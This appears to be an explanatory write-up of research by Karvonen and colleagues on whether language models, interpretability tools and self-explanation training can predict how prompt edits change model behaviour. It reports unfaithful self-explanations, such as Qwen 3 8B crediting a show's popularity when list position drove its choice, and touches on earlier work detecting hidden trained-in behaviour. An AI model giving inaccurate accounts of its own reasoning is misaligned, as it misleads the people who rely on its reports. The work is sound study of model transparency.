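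The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. For 479 claims whose edit had changed the behaviour, a judge model searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for an explicit statement of the cause, and found one for only 3 claims (0.6%). Such statements appeared in 0.02% of all the descriptions that the predictor had requested. Searching the descriptions for every token found a stated cause for only 1.2% of the claims, so the predictor's choice of tokens cannot be the only reason these statements were rare.

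Vaguer clues were common but added little information beyond what was in the conversation. The descriptions contained at least one for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding this information to a prediction based on the conversation alone raised the score by only 0.001.

Some clues were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, its prediction had been correct.

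The tools also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

Earlier studies found that the same kinds of tools helped uncover hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. For example, a secret word may show up in the activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is usually visible in the prompt, and the predictor lacks information about how that cause affects the response. Karvonen and colleagues can't tell whether the activations lack this information or current tools fail to extract it. They did not let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because that would be close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

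Supporters of these tools often argue that they are most useful for suggesting causes to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. An outsider could have guessed these causes, as is true of many of the reasons people give for their own actions, but four cases are too few to settle the matter.

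### Learning from edited prompts

The verified claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues used them to train Qwen 3 8B and the much larger Qwen 3.5 397B. Each model was shown its own earlier responses and trained to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Claude had run the investigations for Qwen 3 8B, while Qwen 3.5 397B had investigated itself, so its training did not rely on a stronger model's investigations.

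Neither model's training included examples designed around planted hints, but both models got better at judging whether a hint had influenced them. In one classification test, users asked whether somebody had behaved badly and added their own opinion. In the other, multiple-choice questions contained cues such as a professor's supposed answer. The table gives accuracies calculated from the published error rates, and guessing would give 50%. The outsider is Claude Opus 4.8, which received the same conversation and question.

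| Model and test | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Both models also improved on claims about new conversations, including some in which another program had deliberately put them in difficult situations. Their scores there were within 0.03 of Claude's. The improvement was much wider than earlier training with hints had achieved, but a strong outsider could do about as well without any training on the model.

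Karvonen and colleagues tested for special knowledge directly by repeating Binder's comparison with Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other model. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

Li and colleagues had found a large advantage with nearly the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned its own general habits, which takes more data when the behaviour is so varied. Another possible explanation is self-simulation. A model can work out its answer to a multiple-choice question internally, but it probably can't do the same for a long response to an edited prompt. This still doesn't explain Binder and colleagues' result, since Llama had no advantage in predicting how it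 would react to hints.

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so the verified claims may gradually stop being true of it. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen 3 8B's ordinary behaviour almost exactly the same, but the predictions did not improve.

#### Training on written explanations

A prediction about one edit is of little use to someone who can try the edit, but a written explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained both models to write out the causes that the investigations had found and the experiments that supported them.

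When asked why it had given an answer, Qwen 3.5 397B became better at citing the hint only when the hint had affected its answer, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%. Claude reached 64%. Qwen 3 8B learned to cite the hint almost regardless of whether it had an effect. It cited the user's opinion 84% of the time when that opinion had changed its answer and 82% of the time when it hadn't.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave the explanations to five language models of different strengths and asked them to judge claims about new conversations. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest readers and misled the strongest. These explanations contained confident, specific predictions about what would happen after an edit, and many of the predictions were wrong. The weak readers could still gain from them because they judged the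 claims poorly without help, while the strong readers already did well from the conversation alone, so wrong predictions could hurt them more.

These tests may underrate what the models learned, because an explanation can be mostly right and still omit the particular edit that a reader has to judge. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at behaviour with a single clear trigger, trained models named the trigger more often than untrained ones. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same automated procedure produced both the training data and the answers.

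The untrained models' results differ sharply from those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that ordinary self-explanations helped predictors for all 18 models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used classification with a short list of features, so an explanation could easily name the one that mattered. Also, when their predictors weren't given the explanation, they saw only a bare answer, whereas Karvonen's readers saw the whole response and so had less to learn from an explanation.

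Perhaps most importantly, Karvonen and colleagues selected unexpected behaviour, for which the obvious reason is more likely to be false. In one case, Qwen 3 8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. Most observers would have guessed the same. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.
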